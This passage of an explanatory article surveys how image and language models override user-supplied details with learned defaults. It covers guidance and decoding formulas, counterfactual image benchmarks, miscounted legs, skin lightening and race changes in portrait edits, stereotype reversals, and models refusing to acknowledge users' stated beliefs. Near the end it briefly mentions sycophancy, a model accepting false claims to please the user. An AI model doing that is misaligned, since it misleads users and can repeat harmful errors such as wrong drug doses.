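e(x) + a × [e(x, I) − e(x)] + b × [e(x, I, T) − e(x, I)].

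Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with a between 1 and 1.5 and b between 5 and 10. At these settings, the exponent on p(x | I) in the product formula, a − b, is negative. This pushes the output away from images that are likely given the input picture alone, so an incidental detail can disappear along with the things the user wanted changed.

Suppose a photograph shows a teapot with two spouts and the instruction is to make it silver. With invented numbers, two spouts have a probability of 10% with no input, 90% with the photograph, and 80% with the photograph and the instruction, because most silver teapots in the training data have one. With both strengths at 1, the second spout survives in 80% of edits. With a = 1.5 and b = 7.5, the odds of keeping it are

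(1/9) × 81^1.5 × (4/9)^7.5 ≈ 0.19,

which is a probability of about 16%. Here 81 is the factor by which the photograph raised the odds and 4/9 the factor by which the instruction lowered them. The instruction said nothing about spouts and reduced their probability by only 10 points, but the high strength multiplied that small effect many times over.

Raising a to 2 would bring the second spout back to about 62%. But raising this image setting can also erase details the user supplied. If the photograph shows an ordinary teapot and the user asks for a second spout, the photograph is evidence against one, and a higher a amplifies that evidence. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) describes the same dilemma, in which more image guidance preserves detail but weakens the instruction, while more text guidance risks excessive edits.

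Brooks and colleagues observed this trade-off when they varied the image strength from 1.0 to 2.2, and they adjusted both settings for each picture. In some of their failure examples, the tool changed the picture too much or edited more than the intended object. It also reproduced associations between profession and gender when told to make people look like flight attendants or doctors.

### The same formula for text

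Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied the idea to language models under the name context-aware decoding. The program runs the model on the question with the supplied document and again without it, then combines the two scores for each possible next token:

combined score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it.

Scores are log-probabilities plus a constant, so this is the product formula for a single token, with t = 1 + α. Shi and colleagues note the similarity to classifier-free guidance. In their example, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many times Argentina has won, the language model LLaMA still answers "two". Subtracting the scores computed without the document makes this outdated answer less likely.

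The gains were large for the models of the time. On Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the answer in the passage 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with α = 1. On proverbs with a changed ending, its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. But it also improved from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original, unaltered passages, so part of the gain probably came from using the passage better in general and not from suppressing stored answers.

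The method can reduce accuracy when there is no conflict. In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested it on ordinary questions with documents. It lowered FLAN-T5-3B's accuracy from 46.0% to 38.9%, although it helped another model. When they applied the extra strength only to tokens whose probabilities suggested a conflict, FLAN-T5-3B's accuracy rose to 48.8%.

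### When the context may be wrong

All these methods assume that the context deserves more weight. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, drop that assumption by letting t fall below 1, where the formula averages the two sources instead of going beyond the context. For each token, their program does the following:

1. It compares the highest probability in the prediction with the context to the highest in the prediction without it.
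2. It measures how much the two predictions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. If the prediction with the context is more confident, it adds this difference to 1 to get t. Otherwise it subtracts the difference from 1.

Suppose a model gives Paris a 95% probability of being the capital of France, and a false passage changes this to 80% for Lyon and 20% for Paris. The prediction without the passage is more confident, and the two predictions differ by about 0.48, so t is about 0.52. The product formula then gives Paris 67%. Ordinary decoding would have answered Lyon, and context-aware decoding would have raised Lyon's probability above 80%.

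To test the method, Jiang and colleagues first checked which facts each model knew, using three wordings of every question. They then supplied right or wrong passages. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

| Model and decoding | Model wrong, passage right | Model right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
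| Llama 3 8B, context-aware | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, conflict-aware | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, context-aware | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, conflict-aware | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

Context-aware decoding scored badly even when the passage was right, partly because a strength of 2 also distorts when the model stops. Llama 3 8B often gave the right answer and then kept copying from the passage, while Qwen2.5 7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Both count as failures under exact matching, so these scores overstate how often the method picked the wrong fact.

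Conflict-aware decoding helped the models keep correct answers, but they still lost most of them when given false passages. It could also hurt performance when the passages were reliable. On Natural Questions, a standard collection with trustworthy documents, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 60.4% to 48.4%, although Llama 3 8B rose from 31.6% to 36.4%.

The method uses confidence as a substitute for reliability, but a clearly worded false passage can produce a very confident prediction. If the passage in the Paris example had made Lyon 99% likely, t would have risen above 1 and strengthened the error. Confidence is also no guide to whether a passage is a mistaken document or a stipulation. In a story that makes Lyon the capital of France, changing the answer to Paris would override what the user stipulated.

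## Why do image models draw and see the usual instead of the unusual?

Watch advertisements usually show the hands at about ten past ten, and photographs of wine rarely show a glass filled to the brim. Image generators became known for reproducing both patterns even when the prompt specified a different time or level. At least one newer model can avoid this. The blog post *OpenAI's Image 2 Just Killed the King* describes asking OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for a wine glass filled to the top with a clock behind it reading 3:50. The glass was full, and the clock read "close to 3:50".

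The small error on the clock, a matter of minutes, shows imprecise drawing rather than an override. A return to the usual ten past ten would put the hour hand just past the 10, whereas at 3:50 it is almost at the 4. A single picture can't show how often the model succeeds. The post credits the model's autoregressive design, which builds a picture piece by piece as a language model builds text, and says that diffusion models tend to copy typical fill levels. Larger tests don't support such a simple contrast between the two designs.

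### Pictures of a world with different laws

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu et al., 2026) tested 14 image generators on requests that contradict the laws of nature or society. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food whenever the farmer comes, until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. The benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios based on school-level physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the candidate scenarios, and five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 of them and kept about a third.

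Each scenario has three versions, which an invented example can illustrate:

- Factual: a burning candle in a still room.
- Changed law with its result: hot gas sinks in this world, so the candle's flame points down.
- Changed law only: hot gas sinks in this world. Draw a burning candle.

The middle version is the best test of an override because the prompt specifies what to draw. A model that fails the last version may not have inferred what the law implies.

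The table shows average scores from 0 to 1, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

| Model | Factual | Law and result | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

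Every model did worse when the law changed, but the commercial models' scores fell much less than those of the open models. The autoregressive model Janus-Pro-7B scored lowest of all 14 models on both kinds of changed-law prompt, well below the diffusion model FLUX.2-dev. Autoregressive design alone therefore does not make a model follow unusual requests.

BAGEL-CoT is a version of BAGEL that reasons before it draws. Over five runs scored by a second judge, Qwen3-VL, reasoning raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.44 when the prompt gave the result and from 0.17 to 0.29 when it gave only the law. Reasoning helped even when there was nothing to deduce. In the altered puzzles, by contrast, long reasoning often led models back to the familiar problem.

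These models are no longer the newest, and current ones may well score higher on CF-World. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) reports that Google released Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025. By December 2026, Meow Apps' *AI Image Model Comparison*, an ongoing personal comparison, ranked GPT Image 2.6 first for quality.

### How the scoring affects the drop

For each picture, the judge answers several weighted questions with a number from 0 to 1, and the raw score is

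sum of (weight × answer) / sum of weights.

Questions about whether the main subject follows the stated law have a total weight of 12 to 16. Questions about the consistency of the rest of the scene have a total weight of 7 to 9, and those about basic image quality 1 to 3. A flawless picture of an ordinary candle would therefore score very low on a changed-law prompt.

If a model's raw score on the factual version of a scenario is below 0.5, it gets zero for both changed-law versions, however good those pictures are. Lei and colleagues use this rule to avoid crediting an apparent success when the model cannot draw the ordinary scene. They chose 0.5 because it agreed best with people's judgments of whether the main subject was recognisable, matching 94% of them in a sample of 150 pictures.

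The rule lets ordinary inability lower the changed-law scores, but that effect cannot explain the whole drop. If a share f of the scenarios falls below the threshold, the average factual score can be at most 1 − 0.5f. Qwen-Image's factual average is 0.80, so the rule zeroed at most 40% of its scenarios. Even at 40%, its overall average of 0.38 on prompts that gave the result would mean that the remaining scenarios averaged only 0.38 / 0.6 ≈ 0.63, although their factual pictures would be nearly perfect.

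The judges' instructions may also explain some of the drop. For factual prompts, the researchers asked Gemini whether the picture generally captured the main idea. For the other two versions, they warned it that models often draw normal objects and told it to check carefully. They told Qwen3-VL to look for flaws. Qwen3-VL gave Nano Banana Pro 0.95, 0.67 and 0.59, so the size of the drop depends on the judge. Both judges still scored the commercial models higher than the open ones on the changed-law prompts.

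### Prior or inability?

Lei and colleagues ran three follow-up tests on the ten open models. In one, the models had to apply 33 rules in their normal and altered forms, such as gravity that pulls left, right or up, using simple symbols to make the drawing easy. The models did badly even with normal rules, scoring between 0.19 and 0.61. They averaged 0.38 on normal rules and 0.33 on altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. A preference for the familiar rule therefore can't explain most of the failures on this test.

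The paper describes the altered-rule scores as collapsing to 37% of the factual ones. That figure fits only Janus-Pro-7B, which fell from 0.19 to 0.07. Most of the other models lost less than a fifth of their score.

In the next test, the models had to draw two things together, without applying any rules. They averaged about 0.97 on common pairs and 0.85 on 113 rare ones. This is better evidence of a prior, because the models could clearly combine two things in a picture. But the effect is modest, and some rare pairs may be harder to draw for other reasons.

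In the last test, the researchers kept the changed law but replaced familiar nouns in the stated result with descriptions. In the candle example, "flame" might become "a glowing tongue of hot gas". If the noun triggers the usual picture, avoiding it should help. All ten models improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09, with the largest gain in FLUX.2-dev. Descriptions can also give more visual detail than nouns, so some of the gain may come from that detail rather than from weakening the prior.

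Lei and colleagues conclude that the main problem is reasoning about rules. That explains failures on prompts that gave only the law better than failures on prompts that gave the result, where a model could ignore the law and draw what the prompt describes. The large drop on those prompts is still partly unexplained. The follow-up tests also left out the commercial models, so the prior and inability could contribute to failures in different proportions in Nano Banana Pro.

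Human graders found a similar mixture in older open models. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of difficulty. The best model succeeded on only 6.67% of prompts that reversed a normal relation. But all five scored zero on prompts for a specific number of objects, so a wrong number of legs from one of these models would be weak evidence of an override. Unusual content was not always an obstacle, since the best model succeeded on 76% of prompts whose foreground did not match the background.

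This weakness also hinders research on models that read images, because researchers need pictures of unusual things to test those models. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when they asked it for an Audi with five rings in its logo.

### Counting the legs that should be there

Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, producing images such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and discarded the poor ones by hand. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count features such as the legs or stripes. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the usual version. For animals with an extra leg, the models' accuracy was 2.12%, but people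 could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

The 100% score shows that the models recognise a puma, not that they can count its legs, since they could answer "four" from memory. Several of the other results help to separate these abilities:

- Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.1% and more than halved the share of usual answers, so the surroundings seem to prompt the usual answer.
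- Telling the models to rely only on what is visible added just 1.87 points. Confusion about whether the question concerned the picture or the species is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.
- Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to count, got 74.4% of the animal pictures right, so lack of counting skill probably matters in the larger models.

The usual answer may come from the rest of the image rather than from training. Vo and colleagues also invented grids in which every cell but one followed a pattern, and asked models about the odd cell. More than half of the wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

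GPT-5 scored 30.7% on the whole benchmark, with 84.7% on altered chess positions but only 4.8% on animals. Among reasoning models, accuracy on some questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined.

To find where the information was lost, the researchers examined a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. Its vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model uses to answer. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3% of the time, but the complete model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged ones.

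Vo and colleagues infer that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. But they made the five-legged animals by editing pictures, so the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of editing. The complete model also told four plain rectangles from five correctly only 65.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the classifier. Rectangles have no usual number, so this model often fails to use what its encoder detects even when no prior conflicts with it.

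### Sixteen worked examples

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues at Princeton tested more directly whether models have the skill but don't use it. They put worked examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the right answer. The tasks were to count an animal's legs, name its colour, name the shape of a traffic sign, say which way an object faced, and say where one object was relative to another. The main collection had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign.

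The examples came from the same task as the question but never included the picture being asked about. They covered the different answers as evenly as possible and mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones, so a model could not succeed by repeating the most common answer. With sixteen examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 27.2 figure may be a little high, because the gains listed for the five tasks average about 23 points on altered pictures. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version rose by 15.1 points on altered pictures and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones.

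Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, and sixteen pictures are very few for learning to count. If the examples had only taught the format of the answer, the model should have improved on both kinds of picture. Wang and colleagues instead describe the model as selecting between ways of answering, and suggest that the examples make it more likely to answer from the picture rather than from memory.

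A simplified version of their formula shows what this predicts. Let q be the probability that the model looks, and a its accuracy when it does. If remembering is always right for ordinary pictures and always wrong for altered ones, then

accuracy on altered pictures = q × a

accuracy on ordinary pictures = q × a + (1 − q).

Suppose that a is 90% and that examples raise q from 40% to 70%. Accuracy on altered pictures rises from 36% to 63%. On ordinary pictures, looking is slightly less reliable than remembering, so accuracy falls from 96% to 93%. Leg counting follows this pattern. Both larger Qwen3-VL models improved by about 30 points on altered animals and lost 6 or 7 on ordinary ones.

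One objection is that accuracy on ordinary pictures was already too high to rise much. The 32-billion-parameter model's results on colour naming partly answer this. Examples raised its accuracy on altered pictures from 70.0% to 96.7%, removing 89% of its errors, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 91.7% to 87.9%, increasing its errors by 46%.

In two models, the researchers also located the parts of the picture's internal representation that corresponded to the usual answer, such as "peacock", and hid them while the model answered. As a control, they hid the same number of other parts at random. The table shows combined accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures. The researchers used examples only for the results in the last column.

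| Model and task | Nothing hidden | Random parts hidden | Cues to the usual answer hidden | Sixteen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, legs | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, legs | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |

Hiding information cannot teach a model to count, so these gains are strong evidence that recognising the animal had kept the model from using a counting skill it already had. But even with examples, Qwen3-VL 32B got nearly half of the leg counts wrong.

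### Where the inference fails

Examples can also improve accuracy by making a model more likely to guess unusual numbers, even if it sees no better. A prompt full of three-legged birds and one-legged dogs may have this effect because it suggests that odd animals are common in the test. Some of the gain does not depend on such hints. When the examples showed only plain shapes to count, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on animals still rose from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half of the full improvement.

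The problem is worst in the task about which way an object faces, where the largest Qwen3-VL model gained most. In that task, all of the altered pictures showed objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary pictures did. The examples may just have made "up" and "down" seem more likely answers, although the question always listed them as options.

A lack of improvement is equally hard to interpret, because a model that fails with two examples may still have the skill. Vo and colleagues had already tried giving models two examples, one of a normal animal and one of an altered animal. They reported that the examples did not help, though in their figures GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, while o4-mini's stayed below 2%. o4-mini also sometimes responded that the labels might be wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute such weak results to too few examples with too little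 variety in the answers.

When Vo and colleagues added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 60.8%. The hint reduced how often o4-mini gave the usual number from 97% to 13%, but only 8.3% of its answers were correct. So o4-mini was also bad at counting, which had been hard to see while it almost always gave the usual number.

Examples do not seem to fix a weakness in counting. When Wang and colleagues had models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which no number is typical, examples did not reliably help, and accuracy fell for some numbers, such as 10 and 15. Examples also improved accuracy on altered animals less when the animals had four or five legs than when they had fewer.

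Even when a model has the skill, examples are hard to use for someone with one odd photograph. They have to match the task closely, so the user would have to know in advance which detail the model was going to miss. Examples about animals' colours raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on leg counts by only 2.5 points, and examples about the shapes of traffic signs lowered it by 6.9 points.

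## What happens to people's stated or pictured identities?

Image models can also replace unusual details with typical ones in pictures of people. Someone who uploads a photograph and asks to appear as a company director expects a new suit and the same face. The photograph shows what the face looks like, so a model that also lightens the skin or narrows the nose overrides information the user supplied. The result can look natural enough that only people who know the person would notice the change.

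### Edited portraits

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open editors on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 instructions to each portrait, for a total of 5,040 edited pictures. Half of the instructions gave the person an occupation, such as politician or cleaner. The other half suggested a vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair or collecting free food. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

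Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each result with the original. They scored skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 meaning no change. They rated the skin as lighter in 72–75% of edits of Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White ones. On a separate scale from 1 (same race) to 5 (complete change), the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as a change of apparent race. The table shows how often that happened, in percent.

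| Original portrait | FLUX.2-dev | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.7 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Indian | 18.5 | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| Latino | 15.1 | 14.2 | 11.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 17.9 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 15.1 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| East Asian | 9.6 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| White | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from about 240 edits of only 12 faces, so small differences between groups are unreliable, but all three editors changed White portraits least.

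Human raters saw much smaller shifts in skin tone than the automatic judges recorded. Thirty people scored 500 of the edits, with three people rating each one. Their averages for the three editors were 0.18 to 0.22 points above "no change", compared with 0.46 to 0.64 for the automatic judges on the same pictures. The human scores still differed significantly by race, in the same direction.

How the researchers combined the two automatic scores probably explains some of the difference. When the judges were one point apart, the researchers rounded the average up. A picture therefore counted as lighter if one judge saw slightly lighter skin and the other saw no change, but as unchanged if one saw slightly darker skin and the other saw no change. This rule probably inflates the lightening rate for every group, so the contrast between groups is better evidence than any single rate. Even so, part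 of the contrast arises because pale skin has less room to become lighter, and the 44% rate for White portraits suggests that the editors brighten faces in general. Brighter lighting is a less likely explanation for the changes in apparent race.

Describing the person in words reduced the changes. Seo and colleagues had a model list each person's visible features, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones", and put the list before the instruction. They avoided labels such as "Black" because these might call up a stereotype. They report this result only for the editor FLUX.2-dev, where race-change scores fell for portraits of every group except White people, for whom they barely changed.

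The size of this improvement is unclear. The reported reductions average 0.87 points across the seven groups, but FLUX.2-dev's average score had been 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. The descriptions also made the requested edits less complete, lowering the score for edit success by 0.43 points.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, the models received one male and one female portrait and a sentence about two occupations. FLUX.2-dev produced the stereotypical gender for the occupation in 84% of cases, and Qwen-Image-Edit did so in 86%. It is hard to tell how much of this is gender bias, because most of the sentences contain a pronoun that agrees with the stereotype, as in "The nurse is very nice to patients so the chief thanked her." An editor that drew a female nurse may only have followed the sentence. Sentences whose pronouns contradict the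 stereotype would be a better test.

### Requests that reverse a stereotype

In 2023, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and his colleagues asked the image generator Midjourney for pictures of Black African doctors treating sick white children, to invert the "white saviour" pictures common in charity appeals. According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white kids* (2023), the children almost always came out Black, and the doctors were white in about 22 of more than 350 pictures. The generator had little trouble drawing Black African doctors or suffering white children separately, but it usually failed to combine them. A request for traditional African healers helping white children produced one matching picture in 152 attempts.

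Most of these failures therefore changed the patients and left the doctors as requested. A complete reversal was rarer, but the Ethox Centre, the Oxford bioethics centre where Alenichev worked on the project, shows one in which a prompt for a Black doctor and white children produced a white doctor and Black children.

Alenichev did not present this as a rigorous study, and Midjourney 5.1, the version he used, is now more than three years old. Later repetitions are just as informal. Axbom's *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* describes similarly poor results from the free web version of Stable Diffusion. In February 2026, Alenichev told a panel about newer experiments with Midjourney. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (Sadki, 2026) reports that a complex prompt eventually produced the requested scene, but further rounds of generation gradually reverted to a white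 doctor and Black children. Sadki gives no counts or version number, so the account cannot show whether the problem has become less common.

Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, trace such pictures to decades of real photographs that show Africa mainly as a place of misery and wildlife. They expect correcting datasets to help only in the short term, because the original photographs and the history behind them remain. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since developers rarely disclose their training data.

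Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. They wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts, each about a single scene. The neutral prompt leaves some attribute open, another asks for the stereotype, and the third asks for its opposite. For "a mover helping with relocation", the open model Qwen-Image drew a man. When the prompt asked for "a woman mover", the model still drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled.

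Each prompt produced three pictures, and another model judged which attribute each one showed. The table groups the scenes by how strongly Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype when the prompt was neutral.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 80.9% | about 53% |
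| All three | 97.3% | about 54% |

In the last group, 31.0% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite of a stereotype showed the stereotype instead, compared with 2.8% in the first group. Most failures in the first group showed neither attribute, probably because many of those attributes are hard to draw or to recognise. Some of the rise in success between the first two rows may therefore be due to easier subjects.

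The researchers chose these scenes from 4,705 candidates because Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype in them, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary requests. But the pattern does not depend on that choice. In Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the scenes, the difference in success between the two kinds of request grew from zero to 58.6 points as the model's default became stronger.

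Newer models have similar defaults. On neutral prompts, GPT Image 2 scored 3.49 on a five-point scale of stereotyping, slightly above Qwen-Image's 3.39. But a neutral prompt leaves the choice to the model, so this score doesn't measure how often GPT Image 2 overrides a stated attribute.

### Why the burden is unequal

Simple arithmetic explains why these errors fall mainly on people who are unusual for their setting. Let p be the share of training pictures of a setting that show people like the one requested. Let w be the chance that the model neglects the request on this point and draws someone at random in proportion to the training pictures. Then

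override rate = w × (1 − p).

If 95% of pictures of movers show men and w is 30%, a request for a male mover goes wrong 1.5% of the time and a request for a female mover 28.5% of the time, which is 19 times as often. If 10,000 requests have the same gender proportions as the pictures, 9,500 are for men and 500 for women, and about 143 of each go wrong.

A model that draws the most common person whenever it ignores the request is even less fair. It makes no errors on the men and 150 on the women. Total errors fall from 285 to 150, so this model would score better on a test that reports only average accuracy. Correcting every "Micheal" to "Michael" had the same drawback.

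Dai and colleagues found that reversion to the default rose from 2.8% to 31.0% as the default became stronger, which is consistent with the formula. The formula covers only reversion, so it does not predict their overall success rates, which also depend on whether the model can draw the attribute at all.

Whether a model overrides a person's stated or pictured identity depends on conditional frequency, meaning how common that kind of person is given everything else in the request. Women are half of humanity but may be rare among pictured movers. White children are common in photographs, but presumably not in photographs of African doctors at work. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women could still produce the error if nearly all its movers were men. Strong guidance can make the error more common.

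Ladhak and colleagues found in 2023 that text summarisation models sometimes replaced a person's stated nationality with the one their name suggested. If almost everyone with a certain name in the training data is Korean, the name makes "French" improbable even when the document states it. Migrants and their descendants are most exposed to this error because their names often suggest a nationality other than their own.

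Pictures are little help in testing whether a model gets a person's nationality wrong, because the error can't be detected when both nationalities look the same. *IMPLICIT-Bench* includes 35 contrasts of nationality, but the automatic judges could not tell which nationality was meant in at least 86% of the neutral pictures.

The people affected also have to do more work to get a correct result. Michigan Public reports that the Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant older Africans on a fashion runway and received "tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people". He succeeded after supplying about 40 reference pictures, some of which he had retouched. Seo and colleagues raise the same objection to their own remedy, because the users whose faces the editors change most are the ones who would need to describe their faces in detail.

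### When the developer changes the people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini made a very different error when it drew people of colour in historical roles where they made no sense, such as those in the title of the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained at the time that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

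A learned prior would have favoured white people in these pictures, since they presumably appear in nearly all pictures of Vikings in the training data. Instead, an instruction the user could not see took precedence over what the user meant, as with the assistant that answered in kilometres, so this was not an override in the sense used so far. The user still receives pictures of the wrong people without an explanation, but the remedy is different because a developer can quickly withdraw an instruction, while correcting a learned association may require new training data.

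*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) produced a similar overcorrection experimentally by adding diversity instructions to requests for pictures of people in various occupations. Grok-2 then often drew only women as chief executives, software engineers and teachers, and it drew few or no white people in several occupations. FLUX changed much less, so an instruction that is too strong for one model can be too weak for another.

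*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that most of the models it tested avoided inserting people who did not belong but showed too little variety where variety was appropriate. They also did better when the prompt stated an attribute outright, as "firewoman" does. This is compatible with the failures in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which consists of scenes chosen for their strong defaults, because stating an attribute helps least where the stereotype is strongest.

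### Beliefs the user has just stated

Models can also override what users say they believe. The benchmark KaBLE includes questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, because the user has just stated the belief. A model that answers no is treating a question about the user's beliefs as a question about whether X is true.

In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on KaBLE's 13,000 questions. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models released from GPT-4o onward were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief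 than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely.

The newer models judged whether statements were true with about 91% accuracy. When a belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", their accuracy dropped by only 1.6%. They could evidently separate a belief from the facts, but often failed to do so for the user. This may be because people who tell a chatbot what they believe often want to know whether they are right, whereas a sentence about Mary sounds like a comprehension exercise. Attributing a passage to "Bob" probably worked for the same reason in the experiments on prompting.

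The question is also odd because people rarely ask what they themselves believe. James Zou, who led the study, gives a more natural version in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. Zou says ChatGPT will explain that the 10% figure is a myth instead of acknowledging the belief. He argues that an adviser, in medicine for example, has to understand what a person believes in order to help them.

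Nguyen and Salim repeated the test on ten open models in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). The table shows how often, in percent, seven of these models acknowledged a belief. For the last column, the prompt also said that the job was to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts.

| Model | True belief | False belief | False belief, told not to check facts |
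|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

Newer models are not always better. Two of the Qwen 3.5 models, from 2026, did far worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B. But adding one sentence nearly eliminated the failure in most of the models, so their failures came mostly from misinterpreting the task.

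The models' written reasoning points to the same cause. In a sample of 9,000 responses, 42.9% checked whether the claim was true. Gemma 3 12B, for example, noted that the First Crusade did not set out to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and concluded that the user did not assume it had. On false claims, responses that checked the facts were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other responses.

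Varying the instructions provides firmer evidence than this correlation. Across four ways of stating a belief, models acknowledged 48.3% of false beliefs with no added instruction, 37.2% when told to check the facts first, and 80.7% when told not to check them. All the added instructions mentioned "the user's stated belief", and that phrase alone might have helped. But an instruction that merely permitted checking raised the figure only to 56.8%, so most of the improvement seems to come from telling models not to check.

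The wording of the belief also matters. The gap between true and false claims averaged 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it reversed, to −14 points. This would be expected if the models were judging whether the attitude is justified, since it is reasonable to doubt a false claim but not a true one. The result for "remember" is less clear because, in ordinary English, a person can't remember something that never happened, so "no" is a defensible answer when the claim is false.

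Nguyen and Salim also weakened Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. The model then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%, while its accuracy at recognising false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. The method did little for the other nine models.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* tested whether users' beliefs sway models' answers about the world, and found that larger models tended to follow those beliefs less than smaller ones did. Nguyen and Salim found that, within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models were also better at acknowledging false beliefs. Larger models can therefore be better both at resisting a user's mistake and at recognising that the user holds it.

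## When should a model correct the user, and what must it disclose?

A model can recognise what a user believes without agreeing, and often it shouldn't agree. People misremember dates, copy figures from the wrong line and paste in documents that contain falsehoods. Some documents in *ClashEval* gave a drug dose ten times too high, and a model that repeats such a dose without comment could get someone hurt. A model that accepts false claims to please the user is also being sycophantic.

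### False claims inside routine tasks

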